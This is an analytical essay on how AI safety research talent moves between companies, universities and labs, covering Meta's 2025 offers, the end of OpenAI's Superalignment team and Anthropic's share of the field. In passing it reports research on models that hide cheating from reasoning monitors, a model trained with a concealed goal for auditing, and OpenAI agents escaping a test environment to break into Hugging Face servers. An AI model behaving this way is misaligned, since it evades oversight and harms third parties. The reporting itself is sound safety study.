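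By most of these measures, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising around 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly drawing random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. The samples of papers with a company author were less varied on every measure.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 that had published at least 75 AI papers, companies tended to work on a narrower range of topics than other organisations with a similar number of papers. But of the 12 estimates that account for how evenly work is spread over topics, only three are statistically significant at the 5% level, judging by the reported t-values. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also leading universities such as Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Smaller universities, often outside the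 United States, tended to cover a wider range of topics.

Companies specialised in topics such as online advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while universities did more on health and on the legal and ethical effects of AI. Companies also published relatively more research on adversarial attacks, which people would now call safety research. In these attacks, someone makes small changes to an input to trick a model into a mistake.

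These data are more than six years old. They predate the release of ChatGPT, and far fewer people worked on the safety of large language models at the time. They support the view that companies and universities choose different topics, but the balance of topics has probably changed a great deal since.

### If safety research follows the same pattern

None of these studies reports results for safety research separately. Suppose that ten academics who work on alignment join labs, and that their output changes like that of the average mover in the event study. Together they would go from about 21 papers a year to about 7. If their papers were the only way others could learn from their work, each remaining paper would have to be worth

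1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9

of the old ones to make up the difference. Using the smaller 46% fall in AI papers among people who joined the six large companies, the figure would be

1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.9.

Some lab papers could meet that standard. A researcher who can examine a frontier model from the inside may learn things that nobody at a university could, however well funded. The lab can also use unpublished work to make its own models safer, but other labs would not benefit and outsiders could not check it for mistakes.

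The fall in publishing may well be smaller for safety research, because labs seem to publish it more readily than research on making models more capable. Explaining how to detect that a model is hiding something helps competitors much less than explaining how to train a stronger model, and it may impress customers, regulators and potential recruits. Labs that worry about the dangers of AI also have reason to want their rivals to use the same safeguards. Many safety researchers would be reluctant to take a job where they couldn't share their results.

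Even a lab that publishes most of its safety research could hold back the findings that outsiders most need. Some safety results depend on details of how a model was trained, which labs have the same reasons to keep secret as any other trade secret. Other results are embarrassing to the lab. Klinger and colleagues recount how Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. The dispute ended with the departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's research on AI ethics.

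Paper counts may also exaggerate the fall, because databases of academic papers can miss safety research that labs release as posts on their own websites or in reports that accompany a new model. Researchers at universities and nonprofits also post work informally, so comparisons between employers could be biased in either direction.

The loss of teaching depends much less on what a lab allows people to publish. Gofman found that a good replacement prevents the harm, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and labs want to hire them too. Students might be better off if a professor who joins a lab resigns rather than keeping a part-time post that prevents the university from hiring someone else.

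Akcigit and colleagues argue that universities are well placed to do long-term research on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect, though this is their judgement and not a result of their study. Klinger and colleagues' results also suggest that keeping researchers at universities would not by itself keep the field broad, since some of the most prestigious departments were as narrow as the big companies. A donor who wants to support neglected approaches to safety might find more of them at smaller universities than at the famous departments the labs recruit from.

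## Meta's 2025 offers to star researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering a few AI researchers as much as star athletes and the heads of large companies earn. Its latest model, Llama 4, had met a tepid reception, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg kept a list of people he hoped to recruit for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

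Few of the recruits were known for safety research. The case is still relevant because Meta was bidding against companies that employ many safety researchers, and because it is the most extreme test so far of what a lab can gain from high pay.

### The offers

The table lists the best-known offers. Meta has not confirmed any of these sums.

| Recipient | Reported offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
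| Matt Deitke, co-founder of the startup Vercept | $250 million over four years, after declining $125 million | Joined |
| Ruoming Pang, head of foundation models at Apple | More than $200 million over several years | Joined, then left for OpenAI after about seven months |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Refused, joined months later for an undisclosed sum, left in September 2026 |
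| Other staff at Thinking Machines Lab | $200 million to $1 billion over four or more years | Refused at first, though several founders joined later |

Deitke's figure comes from a *New York Times* report, which Asianet Newsable summarises. Vercept's chief executive wrote that the "comp rumors are true", according to GeekWire, but the remark was about Meta's offers in general and gave no amount. Pang's figure comes from Bloomberg, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Tulloch's figure is the least certain. It is the total if every bonus and share paid out in full, and a Meta spokesman called it "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* reports that Meta admitted making offers to others at Thinking Machines but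 said the "details were off".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million, but as total compensation, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. He added that only a few leadership roles paid that much.

The hiring was expensive overall. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) told investors that pay, particularly for AI talent, would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

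The headline sums also overstate what people receive. Much of the pay is in shares that usually depend on performance and may take more than four years to vest, and anyone who leaves early may forfeit the rest. If Pang's $200 million had accrued evenly over four years, seven months' work would have earned

200 × 7 ÷ 48 ≈ $29 million.

### Who came, who left and what they built

By mid-July 2025 Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other AI companies. Ten came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. The total had passed 50 by August, when Meta froze hiring in its AI division, according to CFO Dive. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reportedly refused to sell his company to Meta or take a job at Meta himself. Daniel Gross, then Safe Superintelligence's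 chief executive, did accept a job at Meta.

Some recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks, *The Decoder* reported. Tulloch stayed for less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he put off leaving until Meta had launched Muse, its AI assistant, and a new family of open-source models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company has confirmed it.

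Meta also kept hiring, and by April 2026 five of Thinking Machines' founding group had moved there and three had returned to OpenAI (TNW, 2026). *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta recruited Metz in August. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and gone back to OpenAI earlier that year. Some of these people have now worked at three or four competing labs.

The models and Muse, launched in September 2026, more than a year after Meta set up the division, are the most prominent products of this effort. In the autumn of 2025, long before anyone outside Meta could judge these products, Zuckerberg told investors that the division had "the highest talent density in the industry", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

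### Better people, rivals' people or speed

Deitke's reported package works out at $62.5 million a year, about 0.05% of the $114 billion to $118 billion that Meta (2025) expected to spend in total in 2025. A researcher who made Meta's chips even slightly more productive could be worth that much. The same amount would pay $200,000 each to more than 300 nonprofit researchers, about half the number of technical staff in the 2025 list of safety organisations.

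Such pay might buy ability. If a few researchers have much better judgement about which experiments to run, a company may get more from one of them than from dozens of others.

Hiring a star researcher might also save time. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, reports an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Someone who has already trained one can warn a new employer about mistakes that would otherwise delay it by months. The recruit doesn't have to be more talented than the people already there, and the advantage fades once colleagues have learned the same lessons.

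Or Meta may have been paying partly to take people away from its rivals. Suppose a researcher adds 3 units of progress a year at OpenAI and would add 4 at Meta. By hiring that person, Meta improves its position relative to OpenAI by

4 + 3 = 7,

while the industry as a whole gains only

4 − 3 = 1.

A company trying to catch up may base its bid on how much a researcher would add to its own work. Because a safety method can help everyone, the better measure for safety research is how much the move would add to the work of all labs combined.

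All three explanations predict that Meta would build better models after the hiring, so a good model wouldn't show which is right. A bad one wouldn't show much either, because Meta changed several other things over the same period. It spent heavily on data centres, dissolved its previous group working on general AI and set up three new groups alongside its existing research unit. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) describes how Meta also disrupted its wider engineering staff in the spring of 2026. The recruits could have helped a great deal even while the upheaval held them back.

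To separate these explanations, economists would need to follow many moves between labs and measure the work of both the team that gained a researcher and the team that lost one. If labs were paying mainly for ability, recruits should keep outperforming their new colleagues. An advantage that disappeared after a year or so would suggest that labs were paying for speed, and a large loss at the old lab with little gain at the new one would suggest that they were paying to weaken rivals. Labs keep most of the necessary records private, and most labs are affected by one another's hiring.

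Pay is not the only thing that attracts researchers. Just before Meta's campaign, Fortune (2025) reported an investment firm's finding that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. But if the ratio simply counts moves, OpenAI's larger staff explains part of it. Anthropic also pays very well.

### The argument that star pay harms science

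In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, an essay for *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that teams do the most important science and that strong institutions are a better investment than any individual. They say companies are paying for a myth that technology firms have long believed, the "10x engineer" who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They also worry that companies will drain universities of people who follow their curiosity and criticise the industry independently.

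They base the claim about teams on three studies. One looked at scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 and found that papers by larger teams consistently had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. Another found that the most highly cited scientists tend to have their greatest successes with many coauthors. The third found that Nobel laureates' teams, like everyone else's, have grown over time.

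These findings concern impact per paper, not per researcher. Suppose ten people write one paper together and it draws 60 citations. If they had worked in five pairs, and each pair had written a paper with 20 citations, they would have drawn 100 in total. The pairs would have contributed more overall, even though the large team would have the most successful paper.

Star researchers could be worth their pay even if teams matter. Meta wanted what Zuckerberg called an "elite, talent-dense team", according to Fortune (2025), so it was paying for members of a group. The life-science evidence suggests that losing one leading scientist can reduce the output of dozens of coauthors, which is evidence against the idea that individuals matter little. Sanders and Schneier also praise Google DeepMind as a strong institution, though it competes for the same highly paid people.

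Other research complicates the case for large teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it had built on. Their score is

(A − B) ÷ (A + B + C),

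where A is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite only its references. A paper with 10, 4 and 6 of these would score

(10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3.

The score runs from −1, for work that develops existing ideas, to 1, for work that replaces them.

Scores fell steadily as teams grew. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work and attract attention quickly, while small teams drew on older, less popular ideas and their successes took longer to gain recognition. The pattern also held when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join large and small teams don't fully explain it. Team size still may not be the cause, since people may choose a small team when they have an unusual idea.

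Large teams at the labs are therefore well suited to improving existing safety methods, while finding new approaches also requires many small groups. A lab can run small teams internally, but they would probably share managers and priorities. Groups at separate employers are more likely to try different approaches.

Sanders and Schneier also give little weight to the possibility that high pay draws more people into AI. That effect may be small. The estimates for American inventors described earlier suggest that doubling the rewards in a field would bring in about 10% more people in the short run and at most 25% more over ten years. The largest packages probably influence students less than ordinary lab salaries do. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 million is worth $100,000 on average, and a graduate can earn that much extra in a year or two by choosing a lab over a university. Higher pay across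 AI may also draw people away from safety research if building stronger models pays better.

They advise universities to raise stipends for students and postdocs, limit pay for the most prominent professors, and compete by offering intellectual freedom. Higher stipends could help safety research, because students suffer most when a professor leaves, but limiting professors' pay would make them easier to hire away. Labs can offer the freedom to publish as well as universities can, and by their account, companies that do so can pay researchers less.

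### Pay and hiring in safety research

Public records seldom separate safety researchers from other technical staff, so the best available comparison covers broader groups. The OpenAI figures come from *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026), the Anthropic figures from *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (Ellis, 2026), and the Meta figures from Lutz. The university figure comes from the Census data on AI researchers.

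| Employer | Annual pay | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $245,000 to $685,000 | Research scientists, base pay |
| Anthropic | $155,605 to $600,000, median $315,000 | Members of technical staff in 2025 visa filings, base pay |
| Meta | $305,000 to $581,000 | Research scientists, mid-level to senior |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 | Research posts advertised in 2025 |
| American universities | One in ten earned over $185,700 | AI researchers in 2021, in 2015 dollars |

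The university threshold is worth about $250,000 at 2025 prices, which is less than the median base salary in Anthropic's filings. The institute's top salary was about $190,000. The true gaps are wider because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which at Anthropic can be worth far more than salaries. The company's valuation had risen to $965 billion by June 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026). The same article reports that two Anthropic visa filings from 2026 listed base salaries above $1 million, but it is unclear from the job title whether they were for researchers or executives.

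Pay at nonprofits is harder to establish. Their American tax filings list officers and a few of the highest-paid employees, so the filings are little help in working out what an ordinary safety researcher earns.

Meta's bidding probably affected safety research mainly by raising pay at other labs. After losing staff, OpenAI told employees that it was "recalibrating" compensation. But pay was rising before Meta's campaign. OpenAI's share-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, and in early 2025 standout researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. Nobody has measured how much Meta sped up this rise.

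The clearest case of an outside safety group losing people to Meta came a year later. In June 2026 the company hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that had worked on AI security with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One founder was Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). By early October Meta was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the company remained focused on safety and alignment. It is hard to see what safety research gained from having people who had served several labs and a government agency work for one company for about three months.

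There is no comparable evidence that Meta's offers left nonprofits, universities or government institutes unable to hire. Technical staff at safety organisations were growing by an estimated 21% a year, according to the 2025 list of these organisations, so the labs had not stopped them from expanding. But an organisation can grow by hiring junior people while its senior posts stay empty. Employers outside the labs could show whether this is happening by publishing how long senior posts stay open, how many candidates turn them down over pay, and where departing staff go.

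Scarcity may also give researchers inside the labs more influence over safety. The Brookings essay argues that companies can't easily replace these researchers, who have used this power to resist military contracts and demand protection for whistleblowers. Large share grants could weaken that influence. A researcher who would lose tens of millions of dollars by resigning has a strong reason to stay, and exposing a safety problem would cost them money if the share price fell as a result.

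## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departures that followed

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned within days of each other, and the company closed the team. This is probably the closest parallel in alignment research to the sudden death of a leading scientist. But the two leaders kept working, and several colleagues left the company after them.

### The promise of computing power

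OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. At the time, developers aligned their models mainly by training them to give answers that people rated highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that this would stop working once models became much smarter than the people rating them. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem.

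The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. It named five lines of research meant to make such a system safe to rely on. The team would use AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone (scalable oversight) and study how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks they can't (generalization). It would automate the search for bad behaviour (robustness) and for signs of trouble inside the model (automated interpretability). It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them (adversarial testing).

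OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two.

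About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team had a quarterly budget and could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months.

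### Why the team ended

Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

In November 2023, Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, which he did within days. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his vote, but he never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after this, while another said the trouble had been there from the start.

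Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that life scientists had depended on a star coauthor's influence over grants. Biologists could apply to several funders, whereas a team at a lab depends on a few executives for its computing power, so losing a powerful ally may hurt it much more.

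Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

An article in Lawfare concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is one possible explanation. Another is that the company believed researchers would do more good working directly on its current models. Competition could also lead a company that does worry about catastrophe to put less into safety. 苗正 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, describes a University of Chicago model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts more into speed when there are more competitors.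 Whatever the reason, Kahn's sources establish fairly well that the team usually lost when it competed against other uses of the company's chips.

### Where the research went

The team's best-known paper is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues. People supervising a superhuman model would be weak teachers with a strong student, so the researchers tested what happens when a small model teaches a larger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, many of which were wrong, and measured how much of GPT-4's ability this brought out. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 scores 90% when trained on correct answers, and it scores 75% when trained on the teacher's answers. The share of the gap it has closed is

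(75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5.

GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training was changed to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

At least seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. They include Leike and Sutskever, and three whom Fortune (2024) lists among the departures that summer: Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. *The Information* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed the other two, Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Burns, Kirchner and Leike later published research at Anthropic. Of the remaining five authors, at least three, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, continued to publish safety research at OpenAI.

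OpenAI released several more papers from the team's lines of research in the summer of 2024. One described a model that points out mistakes in computer code, and another described a way of separating the activity inside GPT-4 into 16 million patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Leike was an author of both, so they mostly show what the team had done before he left.

Later papers are better evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested a form of scalable oversight, using a weaker model to read the reasoning that a stronger one wrote out before answering. The weaker model detected cheating on programming tasks, but when the researchers penalised the stronger model too heavily for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing that reasoning down. Gao and Baker also continued to work on interpretability,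 and in late 2025 published a way to train small models with most of their internal connections removed, which makes it easier to trace how they work.

At Anthropic, Leike helped set up and lead a team called Alignment Science. According to 苗正, the team worked on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, automated alignment research and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Burns and Leike co-wrote a 2025 paper with others, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. On three tests, this worked as well as training on correct labels.

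Kirchner and Leike also contributed to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which did almost exactly what the 2023 plan had called adversarial testing. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. OpenAI worked on a related problem with Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and in 2025 they published tests for covert rule-breaking and a training method that reduced it.

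| Line of research in 2023 | At OpenAI after the team closed | At Anthropic after Leike moved |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Continued, increasingly by monitoring written reasoning | Leike's team resumed it |
| Generalization | No clear sequel from the authors who stayed | Burns and Leike resumed it |
| Robustness | Continued, largely as safety training for released models | Leike's team worked on jailbreaks |
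| Automated interpretability | Gao and Baker continued work on interpretability | Anthropic already had its own programme |
| Adversarial testing | Related tests with Apollo Research | Kirchner and Leike resumed it |

All five lines of research continued somewhere in the field. Generalization moved away from OpenAI most clearly, while interpretability stayed there more than the others did. However, author lists don't show how many chips each line received, so work that continued at OpenAI may have been much smaller than the team had planned. OpenAI also no longer pursued the five lines under a single plan with its own leaders and a deadline.

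### Later departures and reorganisations

People outside the Superalignment team were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned earlier that year, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the risks of future, more powerful AI had left. They included John Schulman, a co-founder, who moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab. In October Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had led, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI.

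OpenAI has since hired many other safety researchers. Olson estimates that it had about 200 full-time safety staff in 2026, though under a broader definition than Kokotajlo's. It had more trouble keeping senior safety leaders, six of whom left in the two years to July 2026, by 苗正's count. Leike and Andrea Vallone, who had founded a team that studied how models should behave, went to Anthropic, while Brundage and Steven Adler went to nonprofits.

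苗正 describes OpenAI's Mission Alignment team as Superalignment's successor, but the two had different jobs. OpenAI formed Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, to help keep the whole company true to its mission. It disbanded the team in February 2026 and moved the six members into research and product teams. Mission Alignment had no technical programme comparable to Superalignment's, so its closure is weak evidence of what happened to any line of research.

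The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left that month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice president for research and safety. According to 苗正, Chen said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. Chen also wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

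Chen's reasoning is sensible, since a safety team that first sees a model just before its release can do little to change it. But researchers who work on the next release may have little time left for problems that are years away, which Superalignment was created to solve. A separate team can protect that time only if the company also gives it enough computing power.

### The dismissals of October 2026

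On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company told the newspaper that the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

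The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

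OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what the three had shared. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to do their jobs, and the company may have enforced it more strictly because of what an outsider would learn. Achiam, who had left by then, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging a punishment as severe as dismissal, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

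After OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, he said that the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. Oettl's results suggest that coauthors depend heavily on such advice and criticism. If lab staff begin to fear that asking for comments could get them fired, outsiders could lose much of that advice and criticism even if nobody leaves.

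David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the *Journal*'s report. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's fast pace makes failures more likely and that the time for trial and error is over, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He compared the care AI requires with safety at nuclear plants. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson's complaint was about how the company releases models, so it does not show that alignment research had slowed.

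### Comparison with the deaths of scientists

Superalignment is too small a case to reveal a loss like the 5% fall in output among the coauthors of life scientists who died. Suppose the 25 people who remained had been publishing 50 papers a year between them. Even if nothing had changed, chance would typically move the total by about

√50 ≈ 7 papers

from year to year, assuming each paper appeared independently of the others. A 5% fall would be fewer than three papers. Azoulay and colleagues could detect it because they followed thousands of coauthors.

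There is also no good comparison group. Researchers at Google DeepMind did similar work, but Anthropic was recruiting there too. Arthur Conmy, known for interpretability research, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. The work of those who stayed at OpenAI also changed for several reasons at once. They lost their leaders, moved to new teams and began working with models that write out their reasoning, which made new kinds of safety research possible. Baker and Gao's papers show that some people remained productive, but not whether they would have done more under Leike.

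OpenAI did gain newcomers, including Korbak and Balesni. In 2025, before they joined, Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, and they led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor AI reasoning. Both already worked on safety, so their move added people to the company rather than to the field. In the biologists' subfields, by contrast, most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work there before. OpenAI might well have hired Korbak and Balesni even if Leike had stayed, since safety teams were growing across the industry.

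The evidence most clearly shows that some of the work moved to Anthropic. Leike resumed several lines of research there, with models comparable to OpenAI's, and former colleagues joined him. In this respect the case looks more like the emigration of Soviet mathematicians than like a researcher's death, because Anthropic gained much of what OpenAI lost. The field may have lost only a few months of work while people moved and rebuilt their tools, and it may have gained if they got more computing power at Anthropic.

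But Leike's move also made the field more concentrated. In 2023, two companies had large teams working on how to supervise models smarter than people, and his move made their efforts less independent. The two efforts stayed partly separate because OpenAI kept some of its researchers and hired new ones. Sutskever also founded a third company instead of joining Anthropic.

### What staff can make a company do

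Scarce researchers have power over their employers that counts of papers would miss. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), describes how leading researchers have used it. Some at OpenAI openly criticised a political group that favoured AI development, and Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation and work with lawmakers. It later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An investor in OpenAI told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers.

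It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology, and other sources told Axios that executives were also responding to public opposition to AI and a series of safety incidents. A company that expects regulation may also support a bill to influence its contents. The researchers' criticism came before the change, but so did these other pressures.

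Staff power doesn't always help safety research, either. OpenAI's employees used it most forcefully in November 2023, when their revolt restored Altman and left Sutskever, the Superalignment team's strongest advocate, without influence. Their threat to leave wasn't about alignment research, and many had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. But if Kahn's five sources are right, the team had more trouble getting chips afterwards.

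Staff who left could also lose money by speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman commented only after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. He said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change the terms.

A threat to leave works best when executives can easily give researchers what they want, such as by cancelling a donation. It protects a long research programme much less, because the company allocates chips every quarter and can move staff at any time. Leike's resignation deprived OpenAI of a prominent leader and drew a lot of criticism, but it didn't save the team. The threat is stronger for these researchers if another lab is willing to continue their work, so it weakens as fewer companies have the models and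 computing power to do that.

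## Anthropic as the largest employer of safety researchers

Several of the safety researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, which already had large teams of its own. In the spring of 2026, a safety researcher argued in an online post that Anthropic employed a clear majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, up from less than half in 2024, when it already had the largest share. The researcher didn't think this was necessarily bad, because a company that leads the market can use safer methods that would otherwise lose it too much business. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distort its thinking, the mistake now affects most of the field's best people.

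### Counting talent by skill

The post also said the safety community doesn't really exist independently of Anthropic. One reply called this an exaggeration because there are plenty of other safety organisations, and suggested the real complaint was that too many of them are friendly to Anthropic. Another reply found the idea that only Anthropic and its close partners have much influence on events plausible for technical research but false for governance, policy and public opinion.

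In a separate discussion, a sceptic more directly challenged another person's claim that Anthropic had a majority of the safety talent, especially if the count included people in non-technical jobs. The person replied that they had counted safety staff in spreadsheets over the years, and guessed that Anthropic's share was about 55%. That guess covered only people connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good that has supplied many safety researchers.

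Anthropic had 40 of the 620 technical researchers in the 2025 list of safety organisations, or about 6%, which is far below half. It may not even be the largest employer, since Olson's 2026 figures put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The claim that Anthropic has half of the field's safety research talent therefore depends on how much more a very good researcher counts than an ordinary one.

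Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers and 50 of them are stars. Anthropic employs 200 people, including 40 of the stars. If each star counts as much as 25 other researchers, Anthropic's share is

(40 × 25 + 160) ÷ (50 × 25 + 950) = 1,160 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 53%.

If each star counts as much as five others, the share is

(40 × 5 + 160) ÷ (50 × 5 + 950) = 360 ÷ 1,200 = 30%.

Two people with the same list of names could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic has a majority.

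A proper count would start with a list of everyone who does safety research, including academics and people who spend only part of their time on it, and would need a rule for whether policy work qualifies. It would also need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on a person's employer. Simple citation counts wouldn't work, because a famous lab's papers attract attention whoever wrote them. Experts could instead rate each person's work from before their current job, ideally with the names removed, though in a small field they would recognise much of it anyway. The result should be a range covering several reasonable weightings. Publication records offer a cruder check, since they show who writes papers with whom.

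### What a researcher gains by joining

Some of the most worrying behaviour appears only in large models, so researchers who can study only small ones may be unable to examine it. Researchers outside the labs also risk spending months on a problem that a lab has already solved but not yet written up.

Computing power matters more as AI systems take over part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model and used the results to improve it. The best methods reduced the problems and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers did worse on the same tests, with up to eight hours each to devise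 methods. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with didn't help.

The comparison covers only problems that existing tests can score, and eight hours is very little time for a person to do research. But for this kind of work, access to a strong agent may now matter more than access to an experienced supervisor, which favours the labs. An outside group with a comparable agent could still afford a fair number of training runs, since each one in the study took about half an hour on a single chip.

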